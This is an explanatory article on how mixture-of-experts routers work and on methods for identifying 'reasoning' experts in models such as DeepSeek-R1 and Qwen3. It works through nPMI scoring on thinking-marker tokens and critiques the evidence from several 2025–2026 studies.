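# Finding reasoning experts in mixture-of-experts language models from their activation on thinking tokens

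## How experts, routers and thinking spans work

A mixture-of-experts language model has many small neural networks, called experts, in each layer and runs only a few of them on each token (a word or word fragment). This reduces the computation needed to run a very large model. For example, DeepSeek-R1, which DeepSeek released in January 2025, has 671 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) but uses only 37 billion of them for each token.

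DeepSeek-R1 is also a reasoning model. Before it answers, it writes out its working, often thousands of tokens long, between two markers. Anyone with a copy of the model can record which experts run on each token and look for those that run mainly while the model works through a problem. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) did this for DeepSeek-R1 and Alibaba's Qwen3-235B in *Two Experts Are All You Need for Steering Thinking*. They called the experts most closely tied to the markers and a few related words "cognitive experts", but warned that the cognitive expert is "a hypothetical construct". How much we can conclude from such a finding depends on what a router does and what the markers mark.

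### One layer, step by step

A language model passes text through a stack of layers. At each layer every token has a hidden state, a list of numbers that represents the token in its context. The attention part of the layer first mixes in information from earlier tokens. Then comes the feed-forward part, which in a conventional model is one large network and in a mixture-of-experts model is a router plus a set of experts. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick (2026), in *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs*, give a general form that covers most recent models:

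1. The router multiplies the hidden state by a matrix that has one row per expert. This gives one score per expert.
2. The router selects the *k* experts with the highest scores. The others do not run on this token.
3. A simple function turns the scores of the selected experts into routing weights.
4. Each selected expert processes the hidden state. The layer multiplies each output by its routing weight and adds up the results.

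As an equation, with *h* for the hidden state, *S* for the set of selected experts and *w* for the routing weights:

$$\text{MoE}(h) = \sum_{e \in S} w_e \cdot \text{Expert}_e(h)$$

The model adds this sum to the token's running representation and passes the result to the next layer, which has its own router and experts.

Suppose a layer has four experts, A to D, with scores of 0.9, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2. The router selects the two with the highest scores, A and B. In DeepSeek's models, each selected expert's routing weight is its score divided by the total of the selected scores, so A gets 0.9/1.5 = 0.6 and B gets 0.6/1.5 = 0.4. If A's output is (10, 0) and B's is (0, 5), the layer produces 0.6 × (10, 0) + 0.4 × (0, 5) = (6, 2).

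A list of the selected experts leaves out some of this information. It doesn't show that A has a larger weight than B, and it would be the same if C had scored 0.59 and narrowly missed selection.

Real layers are much wider. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes the architecture that DeepSeek-R1 later reused, and the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) gives the corresponding figures for Qwen3-235B.

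| | DeepSeek-R1 | Qwen3-235B |
|---|---|---|
| Layers with experts | 58 (of 61) | 94 |
| Experts the router can select from, per layer | 256 | 128 |
| Experts selected per token, per layer | 8 | 8 |
| Shared experts, which process every token | 1 | none |
| Selection frequency if the load were perfectly even | 3.1% | 6.25% |

The last row is calculated by division (8/256 and 8/128) and gives a useful baseline for judging whether an expert is unusually active. DeepSeek-R1 has 14,848 routed experts across its layers, so ranking them by how strongly they coincide with some kind of text will always produce a top five, whether or not those experts do anything special.

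### Why training balances the load

Without correction, a router tends to select some experts more often than others. Frequently selected experts get more training, improve, and so receive still more tokens. *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025) reports that a few experts end up processing all the tokens while the rest stay undertrained. This imbalance also uses hardware inefficiently, because engineers spread the experts over many chips and a popular expert keeps one chip busy while others sit idle.

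The older remedy for uneven load is an auxiliary loss, a training penalty that grows with the imbalance. Too strong a penalty makes the model worse, so DeepSeek-V3 relies mainly on a bias, a number that the router adds to each expert's score when it ranks the experts. After every step, the training system slightly lowers the bias of overloaded experts and slightly raises the bias of underloaded ones. The bias affects only the ranking, and the routing weights still come from the original scores.

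In the example above, suppose C has received too few tokens and its bias has risen to 0.35. The ranking now uses 0.9, 0.6, 0.65 and 0.2, so the router selects A and C, even though B's original score is twice C's. The weights become 0.9/1.2 = 0.75 for A and 0.3/1.2 = 0.25 for C. Because selection partly reflects load management, how often an expert is selected is an imperfect measure of how well it suits a text.

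The amount of text over which the load must be even also matters. If every document had to use all experts equally, no expert could run more on mathematics than on poetry. Balancing over large batches of mixed text leaves room for such differences. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* compares two 16-billion-parameter models on text from different domains. Expert use differed more between domains in the model that used biases than in the one that used an auxiliary loss. DeepSeek-V3 does keep a very weak penalty within each sequence, so it is inaccurate to say that the model has no balance loss, as *The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models* (2026) correctly points out. Qwen3 also uses an auxiliary loss, but the Qwen team computed it over the whole batch, with the stated aim of encouraging specialisation.

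Despite the name, nothing in this design assigns an expert a topic. The balancing rules use token counts, and the main training objective rewards good predictions of the next token. Nobody designates expert 182 in layer 39, for example, to handle algebra or reconsidering an earlier step. If an expert has a speciality, it emerged in training and researchers have to discover it afterwards.

*Semantic Specialization in MoE Appears with Scale* (Olson, Ratzlaff and colleagues, 2025) reports that earlier studies mostly concluded that experts follow the identity of the token rather than the meaning of the text. OpenMoE's developers tracked routing in their open model across topics, languages and tasks and found no coherent pattern, though some experts favoured special characters or auxiliary verbs. Studies of other models, including Mixtral from the French company Mistral, reported much the same.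 Later work revised this view. Olson and colleagues found that DeepSeek-R1 routes a word more similarly when it has the same sense in two sentences than when it has different senses, and that the gap was smaller in Mixtral, which has only eight experts per layer. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick found that in gpt-oss-20b, a recent OpenAI model, "apple" activates largely the same experts in everyday text and in code at the first layer, and less similar ones in later layers. Their explanation is that the router is a linear function of the hidden state, and they suspect that OpenMoE had not trained for long enough. The older view still raises the concern that an expert that always activates on a thinking marker may be an expert in that one token.

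### Thinking markers, thinking spans and reflective words

The thinking markers are two special tokens, one that opens the reasoning and one that closes it. They began as a formatting rule. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) describes training a precursor model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, with a prompt that told it to put its reasoning between the markers and its answer after them. The reward gave correct formatting the same weight as correct answers but placed no constraint on the content of the reasoning, so the model learned to fill the space between the markers with whatever led to correct answers.

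A model often does not write the opening marker of its thinking span. Chat software wraps each user message in a chat template, a fixed frame of text that may already contain the marker. A post by lewtun on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, *Chat template foot gun with DeepSeek distilled models*, shows this for a small model that DeepSeek trained on R1's outputs. When asked for 1 + 1, the model returned some working and a closing marker but no opening marker, because the template had supplied it.

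The practice varies for the full-size R1. msr2000, who edited the model's usage notes, recorded that the R1 models sometimes skip the working and produce an empty pair of markers. According to NVIDIA's page for a later version, R1-0528, users no longer need to add the opening marker to force the model to think. Expert activity recorded on that marker may therefore come from a token that the model produced or one that someone else added, depending on the version and set-up.

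Users can switch off Qwen3's thinking. *Does self-distillation improve reasoning?* (2026) explains that the template then inserts an empty thinking block, so both markers are present with no reasoning between them, and the model answers directly after it. Users can also set a maximum length for the reasoning, which the *Qwen3 Technical Report* calls a thinking budget. When the model reaches it, the software stops the reasoning and inserts a sentence about limited time, followed by the closing marker. The model then answers from the reasoning it has so far.

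So three things that people often run together need separate names.

A marker token occupies a single position in the text. When the model processes the opening marker, it has not yet written any of its working, and the experts that run there help predict the first word that follows. Later tokens can still draw on that position through attention, so it may matter more than its length suggests. If the model wrote the marker itself, it predicted the marker at the previous position, possibly with different experts. Markers are also rare, since an answer normally has one opening marker, and R1's answers to 30 competition problems averaged 9,219 tokens in tests by Wang, Chen and colleagues.

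The thinking span is everything between the markers. It contains inferences, but also restatements of the question, punctuation, arithmetic, false starts and chatty first-person English. If an expert runs often across the span, the router could be selecting it for any of these.

Reflective words are words inside the span that suggest the model is reconsidering. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) names "wait" and "alternatively" as frequent signs of this in R1's output, and DeepSeek-AI saw a sudden rise in "wait" during the training of R1-Zero. These words are closer to the content of reasoning than the markers are, but they also appear in text that involves no reasoning, such as a recipe that lists butter or, alternatively, oil. Wang, Chen and colleagues treat "Alternatively" as a marker token too, using it alongside the two thinking markers in their score, which is based on nPMI, a measure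 of how much more often than chance two events coincide.

### Four claims about an expert

A researcher who says an expert is related to reasoning might mean at least four things, each stronger than the one before.

1. *The expert is active during thinking text.* A routing record is enough to support this. She needs the expert's selection frequency inside thinking spans and outside them, ideally on the same subjects, so that mathematics inside is not up against small talk outside. If DeepSeek-R1's router selected an expert for 12% of thinking tokens and 3% of other tokens, the claim would hold. It would remain a correlation.

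2. *The expert influences thinking text.* Here she has to intervene: change the expert's routing weight while the model runs, leave everything else alone, and see whether the working or the answers change. Some change is almost guaranteed, because the output of every selected expert goes into the sum, and a large enough multiplier on any of them will disturb the text. The informative comparison is with the same multiplier on other experts that are about equally active.

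3. *Reasoning fails without the expert.* An improvement from turning an expert up cannot show this. She has to remove the expert and measure how many problems the model still solves, again against the removal of comparable experts. The method of removal matters. If she bars the expert from selection, the router fills the place with the next in rank, whereas if she sets the expert's output to zero, the place stays empty. A model that carries on unharmed does not prove that the expert was idle, since another expert may do the same job.

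4. *The expert serves reasoning and little else.* For this, removal must damage reasoning and spare most other abilities, such as translation, recall of facts and fluent prose. The tests also have to separate reasoning from its usual subject matter. An expert that handles digits would wreck a mathematics benchmark by its absence and leave poetry untouched, which looks like a reasoning expert until someone asks the model to copy out a telephone number.

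Papers in this field tend to make claims higher on this ladder than their evidence supports. Wang, Chen and colleagues write of experts "responsible for meta-level reasoning", and Olson and colleagues conclude that different experts "are responsible for distinct reasoning processes". "Responsible" suggests at least the third claim and probably the fourth. Olson and colleagues' records of which experts run on which tokens can support only the first. Wang, Chen and colleagues go a step further by also amplifying the experts they select and comparing the effect with that of amplifying two random ones.

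## Scoring experts by how often they occur with thinking markers

The routers of DeepSeek-R1 choose from 14,848 experts. Wang, Chen and colleagues, who published their method at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference in 2025, settled on two of them to amplify. They found the two with a score made from simple counts. The procedure has five steps:

1. Have the model answer a set of problems, and record which experts the router selects at every token and in every layer.
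2. For each expert, count the tokens it runs on. Then count how often it runs on one particular marker token.
3. Convert these counts into an nPMI score, which runs from -1 to +1.
4. Do the same for three marker tokens (the opening thinking marker, the closing one and the word "Alternatively") and combine the three scores into one.
5. Rank all the experts by the combined score and take the top few.

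The method takes little extra work. The software records the routing while the model writes its answers, and nobody has to train a second network or label any text. By contrast, sparse autoencoders, which are networks that split a model's internal activity into readable features, take a lot of computing power to train. Researchers at Goodfire trained some on DeepSeek-R1 and found features for backtracking and division, among others.

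Wang, Chen and colleagues call the "cognitive expert" a hypothetical construct. They were inspired by brain research, where stimulating a specialised region can change how people think, but they don't claim to have shown that experts work the same way. They write that they have no theoretical justification for the cognitive expert's existence and that their conclusions are "purely empirical".

### From counts to a score

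Pointwise mutual information (PMI) measures how much more often two events happen together than they would if they were unrelated. Linguists use it to find word pairs that belong together, and Gerlof Bouma proposed the normalised version for that purpose in 2009. Here, one event is that a token is a particular marker, and the other is that a particular expert runs on it. Four counts are enough:

- *M* is the number of answers. Each answer normally has one opening and one closing marker, so *M* is also how often each marker occurs.
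- *T* is the number of tokens in all the answers together.
- *K* is the number of tokens on which the expert runs.
- *k* is the number of markers (say, opening markers) on which the expert runs.

The expert therefore runs on a share *k*/*M* of the markers and a share *K*/*T* of all tokens. PMI is the logarithm of the ratio between the two:

$$\text{PMI} = \log_2 \frac{k/M}{K/T}$$

A PMI of 0 means the expert runs on the marker as often as on tokens in general. Each additional point doubles the ratio of these rates, so an expert with a PMI of 5 runs on the marker 32 times as often as on tokens in general.

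The drawback of PMI is that rare events can reach much higher values than common ones. Normalisation fixes the ceiling at 1. It divides PMI by the value that two events would have if they coincided equally often and neither ever happened without the other. That value is the logarithm of *T*/*k*, which gives:

$$\text{nPMI} = \frac{\log_2(k/M) + \log_2(T/K)}{\log_2(T/k)}$$

The score is 1 if the expert runs at every marker and nowhere else, and 0 if the expert and the marker are unrelated. If the expert never runs at the marker, *k* is zero and the formula is undefined because zero has no logarithm. The score approaches -1 as *k* shrinks towards zero, and the authors interpret -1 as meaning that two events never coincide.

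Wang, Chen and colleagues derive this formula only for the two thinking markers. "Alternatively" can occur many times in one answer and not at all in another, so *M* has to be the number of times that word occurs.

### A worked example

The mathematics problems were the 30 from the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition for American high-school students. DeepSeek-R1's answers averaged 9,219 tokens, so *M* is 30 and *T* is 30 × 9,219 = 276,570.

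Suppose an expert runs at all 30 opening markers and on 1/32 of all tokens. That share is the even-load baseline for DeepSeek-R1, so the expert's overall load is average. Its PMI with the opening marker is log₂(32) = 5. Dividing by log₂(276,570/30) = log₂(9,219), or about 13.17, gives an nPMI of about 0.38.

An expert that runs on all 30 opening markers and no other token has a PMI of 13.17. The divisor is also 13.17, so the expert scores exactly 1.

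An expert that runs on a quarter of all tokens, throughout the model's working, but never at an opening marker scores -1. It would score the same if it ran on half of all tokens or on only ten tokens, because the score is -1 whenever *k* is zero. If an expert carried out a large part of the model's reasoning but the router selected others at the opening marker, this score would rank it at the very bottom.

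### Adding one marker and subtracting two

The authors noticed that some experts scored highly at both the opening and the closing marker. They took this as a sign of broad involvement in reasoning and wanted experts that specialise in starting it. So they added the score for the opening marker and subtracted the score for the closing one. They also subtracted the score for "Alternatively":

$$\text{combined} = \text{nPMI}_{\text{opening}} - \text{nPMI}_{\text{closing}} - \text{nPMI}_{\text{Alternatively}}$$

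They give no separate reason for including the last term, "Alternatively", but it fits their aim of correcting faults such as "underthinking", in which a model keeps dropping one approach for another. DeepSeek-R1 often marks such a switch with this word.

An expert that runs at both thinking markers may simply handle special tokens. Subtracting one score from the other is useful because it lowers the rank of such experts.

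It also has the strange side effect of giving an expert a full point for never running at the closing marker and another for never running at "Alternatively", because subtracting -1 adds 1. The table shows how this affects some imaginary experts in the AIME example. In the last row, "Alternatively" is assumed to occur ten times per answer.

| Where the expert runs | Opening marker | Closing marker | "Alternatively" | Combined score |
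|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only at the opening markers | 1.00 | -1 | -1 | 3.00 |
| At every opening marker and on 1/32 of all tokens, but never at the other two | 0.38 | -1 | -1 | 2.38 |
| The same, but also at one closing marker | 0.38 | 0.01 | -1 | 1.37 |
| Only at the two thinking markers | 0.92 | 0.92 | -1 | 1.00 |
| On a quarter of all tokens, but at none of the three | -1 | -1 | -1 | 1.00 |
| On 1/8 of all tokens, including every "Alternatively", but at neither thinking marker | -1 | -1 | 0.30 | -0.30 |

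The expert in the second row gets most of its 2.38 from tokens on which it doesn't run. It scores far higher than the expert that runs only at the two thinking markers, even though that expert is much more closely tied to them. That expert scores 1.00, the same as an expert that runs at none of the three markers. An expert that runs whenever the model reconsiders its approach scores below zero, although many people would consider it a reasoning expert.

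This makes the general description of the method misleading. The hypothesis is that experts with consistently high co-occurrence with "thinking tokens" are responsible for "meta-level reasoning", but two of the three thinking tokens count against an expert. The combined score finds only experts that run at the opening marker, do not run at the closing marker or at "Alternatively", and run on few other tokens.

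If an expert runs at every opening marker, *k* equals *M*, the first term in the formula disappears, and the opening score depends only on how often the expert runs overall. An expert that runs on 10% of all tokens gets 0.25, one that runs on 1% gets 0.50, and one that runs on 0.1% gets 0.76. Most of the tokens in a long AIME answer are the model's working, so among experts that always run at the opening marker, those that run least often during the working score highest.

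That may suit an expert that only starts the reasoning, but it makes the score a poor way to find experts that do the reasoning. The name "cognitive expert" makes the two kinds easy to confuse.

### The experts it selected

For the sciences, the authors used GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 difficult multiple-choice questions in physics, chemistry and biology. The accuracies they report are consistent with 86 physics, 93 chemistry and 19 biology questions. They ranked the experts separately for each subject and again for all the answers combined. In each pair below, the first number is the layer and the second is the expert within it.

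| DeepSeek-R1 | Mathematics | Physics | Chemistry | Biology | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | (39, 182) | (29, 126) | (7, 197) | (42, 194) | (39, 182) |
| 2nd | (29, 126) | (39, 182) | (39, 182) | (22, 37) | (29, 126) |
| 3rd | (14, 114) | (36, 53) | (22, 37) | (37, 241) | (29, 106) |
| 4th | (27, 45) | (39, 46) | (29, 106) | (43, 61) | (4, 214) |
| 5th | (16, 129) | (24, 159) | (29, 126) | (39, 188) | (50, 120) |

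Experts (39, 182) and (29, 126) both appear in the lists for mathematics, physics and chemistry, and they take the top two places for mathematics, physics and all subjects combined. This overlap is not a coincidence, because two lists of five experts drawn at random from 14,848 would have only about a 1 in 600 chance of sharing at least one expert.

Wang, Chen and colleagues conclude that mathematics and physics share an "underlying cognitive strategy", probably one of symbolic manipulation and structured inference. The counts cannot support this, because the score depends only on which experts run at three kinds of token and how often they run overall, and neither shows whether a step involves symbols or logic. A simpler explanation for why the same experts recur is that the opening marker is the same token in nearly the same place in every subject, so an expert that responds to it there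 will appear whatever the question is about.

The rest of the lists vary much more. The four subjects fill 20 places with 15 different experts, 12 of which appear only once. Biology shares just one expert with any other subject. These differences could mean that some experts specialise by subject, or they could be noise. Telling the two apart would require splitting a subject's questions in half and checking whether both halves produce the same list. The published lists also give only the order, so they don't show whether (39, 182) scores far above the other experts or only slightly above dozens of them.

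The lists for Qwen3-235B are harder to interpret, because one of them is wrong. In the preprint, the mathematics row for Qwen3 is identical to DeepSeek-R1's. It includes experts 182 and 129, although Qwen3-235B has only 128 experts per layer, and these would normally be numbered 0 to 127. Someone probably copied the row by mistake. The other lists are possible:

| Qwen3-235B | Physics | Chemistry | Biology | All |
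|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | (2, 28) | (32, 58) | (2, 28) | (25, 103) |
| 2nd | (74, 65) | (26, 30) | (26, 30) | (26, 30) |
| 3rd | (4, 44) | (68, 35) | (67, 15) | (82, 29) |
| 4th | (25, 103) | (37, 57) | (82, 29) | (67, 15) |
| 5th | (7, 36) | (25, 103) | (25, 103) | (37, 57) |

Experts (70, 47) and (23, 115) were amplified in Qwen3. These may well be its true top two for mathematics, since the same procedure was used for Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1. If so, the two models differ, because DeepSeek-R1's top two experts for mathematics also appeared for physics and chemistry, while neither (70, 47) nor (23, 115) is in any of Qwen3's science lists.

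Qwen3's lists for the three sciences overlap about as much as DeepSeek-R1's. Expert (25, 103) appears in all three, but never above fourth place. Expert (2, 28) comes first in physics and biology but is missing from the top five for all subjects combined. The side effect of the subtraction could explain this, since (2, 28) would lose most of a point in the combined ranking if it ran at just one closing marker in the chemistry answers.

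### What thirty opening markers can show

The mathematics data contain 276,570 tokens, but only 30 of them are opening markers, and those 30 closely resemble one another. One of the prompts that Wang, Chen and colleagues print, for a comparison they ran, ends with a fixed instruction, the tag that opens the model's turn, the opening marker and a line break. In that set-up, the marker is part of the input, and only the problem, which comes before the fixed instruction, changes each time.

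The router chooses experts based on the hidden state, and the hidden states at these markers are probably much alike. So if an expert runs at all 30 opening markers, the evidence is closer to one observation than to 30 independent ones.

Many experts would pass this test. At every token, DeepSeek-R1 runs 8 experts in each of 58 layers, or 464 in total, and Qwen3-235B runs 752. If the router made the same choices at every opening marker, 464 experts in DeepSeek-R1 would run at all of them. The problem being solved has some influence on those choices, especially in later layers, where routing depends more on context. But hundreds of experts could easily still run at nearly every opening marker.

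The two subtractions narrow the set of experts less than one might expect. Suppose the router's choices at the closing markers were independent of its choices at the opening ones. If it chose the same eight experts per layer at every closing marker, about 450 of the 464 would never run there. If it drew a fresh set at random each time, about 180 would miss all 30. Either way, many experts would get the extra point without any special link to the start of reasoning. The subtraction for "Alternatively" removes more of them, since the word occurs more often and in more varied contexts. The remaining experts are then ranked mainly by how rarely they run.

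The closing marker also shows how a small sample affects this score. By chance, an average expert would run at about one of the 30 closing markers. If it runs at exactly one, its nPMI is almost 0, which is correct because there is no association, but if it runs at none, its nPMI drops to -1, the strongest negative association possible. An average expert would miss all 30 by luck about 39% of the time. A single token can therefore move an expert by a whole point in a ranking where fractions of a point separate the top candidates.

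More problems would help with this, but only slowly. The score is the same for "never in 30" and "never in 3,000", although the second is far better evidence. Statisticians usually handle this by adding a small number to every count, so that a zero in a small sample doesn't produce an extreme value.

The model has written none of its working when it processes the opening marker, so the experts that run there can't depend on what follows. This matters when users switch off Qwen3's thinking and the template supplies an empty pair of markers. As long as the text before the opening marker is the same, the routers will select the same experts there, whether 10,000 tokens of working follow or none at all. This is also a familiar situation for the model. According to the *Qwen3 Technical Report*, the training samples for answers without thinking kept the empty block. (Users can also switch off thinking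 with a flag in their message. In that case the earlier text is different, and so the experts may be too.)

An expert can therefore be active at the opening marker even when the model does no reasoning. The expert might still help start the reasoning when the model is free to continue, but establishing that requires an intervention rather than counts.

Experts (39, 182) and (29, 126) ranked near the top for three subjects, with different questions and two different answer formats, so their link to the opening marker in DeepSeek-R1 seems reliable. It is unclear whether they are linked to anything more than that marker.

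### Scores over the whole thinking span

The obvious alternative is to count every token of the working. A simple version takes the share of thinking tokens on which an expert runs and subtracts the share of other tokens on which it runs:

$$\text{difference} = \frac{K_{\text{inside}}}{T_{\text{inside}}} - \frac{K_{\text{outside}}}{T_{\text{outside}}}$$

This can reverse the ranking. Suppose an expert runs on 10% of thinking tokens and 2% of the tokens in the final answer, but never at the opening marker. Its difference is 8 percentage points, which is large when the average expert runs on 3.1% of tokens, but its nPMI for the opening marker is -1. The average expert from the worked example had a combined score of 2.38, but it runs equally often inside and outside the thinking span, so its difference is about zero.

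A whole-span score uses far more of the data, so one token more or less barely changes it, and the tokens come from varied contexts. But tokens from the same answer resemble one another, so the reliability of the result depends more on the number of problems than on the number of tokens.

An expert's rate with thinking markers can be compared with its baseline rate by subtraction or division. Subtraction favours experts that run often. It ranks an increase from 20% to 25% (5 points) above one from 0.1% to 2% (1.9 points), although the second is a twentyfold rise. Division, which PMI uses, favours rare experts. Neither is wrong, but a list of "the experts most associated with thinking" depends on this choice as well as on the model.

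Sharma, Godbole and Shrivastava (2026) made a comparison of this kind in *Depth-Aware Sensitivity Analysis of Mixture-of-Experts Models via Magnitude-Based Expert Masking*. They mainly wanted to find which experts could be removed to make a Qwen model smaller. As a side project, they gave a related model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, 878 prompts asking it to translate C++ programs into Python. They labelled each token as part of the prompt, the thinking or the answer, and recorded which experts ran on it. They then made a grid of layers and experts for each phase and subtracted the answer grid from the thinking grid.

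Some experts ran more during thinking and some ran more during the answer, but many belonged to a shared core, so the experts did not split cleanly into two sets. Routing was broad during thinking, with low to moderate activity across much of the pool, while more experts were inactive during the answer.

That last finding may have little to do with reasoning. The prompts asked for only the translated program, so the answers should be Python code, while the thinking probably mixes English with fragments of two programming languages. Narrower text may simply need fewer experts. Thinking text may also be a poor label for reasoning, which is a larger problem for this type of score than for the marker score, because every difference between thinking and answer text affects this score.

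Sharma and colleagues call their grids descriptive and note that they did not switch off individual experts to see whether reasoning needs them. They say it is risky to use a single count over the whole text to decide which experts to remove, because an expert that rarely runs overall may still be important in one phase. The method also requires knowing where thinking begins and ends, which they could not reliably tell for the newer Qwen3.6, a model they had wanted to study.

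### Scoring experts by the kind of reasoning step

Comparing different parts of the thinking with each other avoids the contrast between thinking and answer. Wang, Fayyaz and Peng (2026) did this in *Routes of Reasoning* with Qwen3-30B-A3B, a smaller relative of Qwen3-235B that has 48 layers and, like the larger model, 128 experts per layer. They collected 1,980 reasoning traces, 330 from each of six sets of problems in mathematics, code, science, general knowledge and common sense. They split each trace into sentences or clauses and had GPT-5.5 label each one as planning, execution, restatement, fact, reflection or conclusion.

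They then asked how much more likely the router is to select an expert during, say, planning than in that set of problems as a whole:

$$\text{score} = p(\text{selected} \mid \text{behaviour}) - p(\text{selected})$$

This score is again the difference between two rates, but both rates come from the same traces. Running often throughout a trace therefore does not raise an expert's score. SteerMoE, an earlier method that Fayyaz and Peng helped develop, also selects experts by differences in how often they run, but it compares pairs of contrasting inputs.

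Three features of the study are missing from the marker method, and each addresses a weakness described above.

At layer 12, the lists of the ten highest-scoring experts for each behaviour were similar across different sets of problems, sharing about seven of ten experts on average. For planning, reflection and conclusion, six of the top ten were the same in all six sets. Layer 12 was chosen because it separated the behaviours most clearly, so the pattern may be less clear at other layers.

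They also shuffled the labels within each trace and repeated the analysis to measure how much overlap arises without any real link to behaviour. The overlap fell to between three and four experts out of ten. That is still much more than the one or fewer that two random lists of ten would share, which suggests that some experts reach the top of such lists for reasons unrelated to the labels. Without this comparison, an overlap of three or four could be mistaken for evidence of a real link.

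Finally, Wang, Fayyaz and Peng checked whether the result depends on the words that open a sentence, such as "Wait" or "Let me". They used the top ten experts from one set of problems to identify sentences with the same behaviour in another set. At layer 36, a sentence with the behaviour ranked above one without it 77% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The figure was still 73% when they left out the first five tokens of each sentence, so the opening words explain only a small part of the result. They acknowledge that words later in the sentence that signal the behaviour could explain more of it, and that leaving out five tokens also excludes the shortest sentences.

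The labels are also a weak point, because they all come from one model and the paper reports no check against human judgement. It notes that planning and reflection are particularly hard to separate when a sentence both expresses a doubt and proposes a check. Counting opening markers avoids this problem because their positions are unambiguous.

Shuffling would be less informative for the marker score. It would move the 30 markers to random positions in the answers, where the contexts vary widely, so hardly any expert would run at all 30. The real marker would easily score higher because its context is nearly constant. A fairer comparison would calculate the same score for another fixed token, such as the tag that opens the model's turn. If the experts for that tag scored as highly as (39, 182) and (29, 126) do for the opening marker, high scores would be a normal consequence of a fixed position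 in a template.

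## What experts do across whole texts and reasoning traces

In 2025 and 2026, four teams measured expert activity across ordinary sentences, exam questions or long stretches of a model's reasoning, whereas the nPMI score depends on three marker tokens. The teams disagree about whether any expert handles reasoning in general, partly because they measured different things.

### Word senses in DeepSeek-R1

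A reasoning expert would have to respond to context, since the same word can appear in an inference and in a shopping list. Olson and colleagues tested whether experts do this, using 1,000 pairs of sentences that share a word. The word has the same sense in both sentences of some pairs and different senses in others, such as "bank" for money and for rivers. They asked DeepSeek-R1 and two sizes of Mixtral to define the word as each sentence used it. They wrote the first line of the thinking themselves so that the comparison would be about the word rather than whatever the model went on to think.

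They then counted how many experts the two sentences had in common at each layer, and corrected the count for chance:

$$\text{score} = \frac{\text{observed} - \text{expected}}{\text{maximum} - \text{expected}}$$

Two random draws of 8 experts from 256 share 0.25 experts on average (8²/256), and two draws of 2 from Mixtral's 8 share 0.5. If DeepSeek-R1 selects eight experts for each sentence and four are the same, the chance-corrected score is (4 − 0.25)/(8 − 0.25), or about 0.48.

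All three models scored higher when the sense was the same, and the gap was wider in the middle layers. The t-statistic, which compares the size of a difference with the noise around it, was 12.1 for DeepSeek-R1, 11.1 for the larger Mixtral and 7.8 for the smaller one. The larger Mixtral came close to DeepSeek-R1 with only eight experts per layer. The paper's title attributes the result to scale, but the three models also differ in their training and in how many experts they have, as Olson and colleagues partly acknowledge. The test also can't show whether reasoning training made a difference, because that would require a comparison with DeepSeek-V3-Base, the model from which DeepSeek trained R1.

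Because the word is identical in both sentences, the difference in routing must come from the context. This is good evidence that routing depends on more than the token's identity, but only weak evidence about reasoning, since sentences that use a word in the same sense also tend to share a topic.

### Grouping the words in a reasoning trace

In their second experiment, Olson and colleagues used DeepSeek-R1's own reasoning as it played DiscoveryWorld, a simulated game about doing science. The model had to find the frequency that would activate a crystal reactor. The researchers collected 200,000 tokens from 100 steps of play, along with the hidden state that was the router's input for each token at layer 7 of 61.

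The first step was to list which experts ran on which words. Experts 81, 89 and 138 often ran on words such as "Wait" and "hypothesis", but the tokens most associated with these experts included "reactor", "microscope" and "crystal". Those tokens name things the model was reasoning about and don't show how it reasoned.

To get past this, Olson and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder, which re-creates each hidden state from a long list of features. Only a few features are active for each token, so each feature often responds to a recognisable kind of text. They chose a word, found the feature it activated most, and compared the experts for other tokens that activated the same feature.

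The other tokens grouped with "Wait" included "bet", "probably", "fail" and "attempt", which the researchers interpret as uncertainty about the current strategy. For each token, they listed the five experts that ran on it most often. Five experts appeared in at least half of these lists, so the grouped tokens shared a fairly consistent set. However, three of the five were again experts 81, 89 and 138, so the grouping had not separated experts for doubt from experts for laboratory equipment.

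The paper's appendix makes a further check possible, because it gives the lists for nine features picked by hand. Seven of them are compared here:

| Word used to find the feature | Experts listed for the most tokens | Share of tokens |
|---|---|---|
| "hypothesis" | 11, 15, 81, 89, 90 | 7 of 7 |
| "consider" | 11, 15, 89, 90 | 10 of 10 |
| "approach" | 15, 81, 89 | 10 of 10 |
| "so" | 15, 81, 89 | 10 of 10 |
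| "UUID" | 15, 136 | 10 of 10 |
| "Wait" | 133, 136 | 8 of 10 |
| "plan" | 11, 81 | 6 of 10 |

The game gives every object a UUID, which is an identification code. The UUID feature has a more consistent set of experts than the features for "Wait" and "plan", which are closer to what most people would call reasoning. The figure for "plan" may be low because most of the tokens listed for it activate its feature only weakly. Expert 15 appears for every token in five of the seven rows, but it may just be often active at this layer in transcripts of this game. The paper doesn't include a comparison with random groups of tokens, which would show how much agreement to expect without any shared meaning.

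Some of the agreement also follows from how routers work. The autoencoder was trained on the same hidden states that the router takes as input, and the router's scores are a linear function of those states. When two tokens strongly activate the same feature, their hidden states share a component, which pushes their expert scores in the same direction. We should therefore expect these tokens to be routed to similar experts whether the feature represents doubt, object codes or commas.

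The evidence also covers only nine of the autoencoder's 28,672 features, at one early layer, in one game, and the training data come to about seven tokens per feature, which is very few. Olson and colleagues write that experts "control the presence of high level reasoning", but they did not change any expert to see whether the reasoning changed.

### Experts that are active in every subject

If some experts handle reasoning in general, they should stay active when the subject changes from algebra to law. In *The Illusion of Specialization*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) looked for such experts in OLMoE, DeepSeek-V2-Lite and Qwen3-30B-A3B. They used MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, and sorted its 57 subjects into nine domains.

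For each question, they recorded the router's weights for all the experts at the last token, then averaged these weights within each domain. An expert became a candidate if it ranked among the top *k* in more than 80% of the domains (at least eight of the nine), where *k* is the number of experts the model runs per token. They kept the candidates with the best combinations of high average rank and stable rank, and called this group the "standing committee".

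Every layer had such a committee of one to five experts. The highest share was in layer 19 of DeepSeek-V2-Lite, where four of the 64 experts received 70.5% of the weight. In layer 33 of Qwen3-30B-A3B, five of 128 received 67%. The top experts were also nearly the same for any two domains. The average overlap (the number of shared experts divided by the number that appear in either list) was about 0.87 in all three models.

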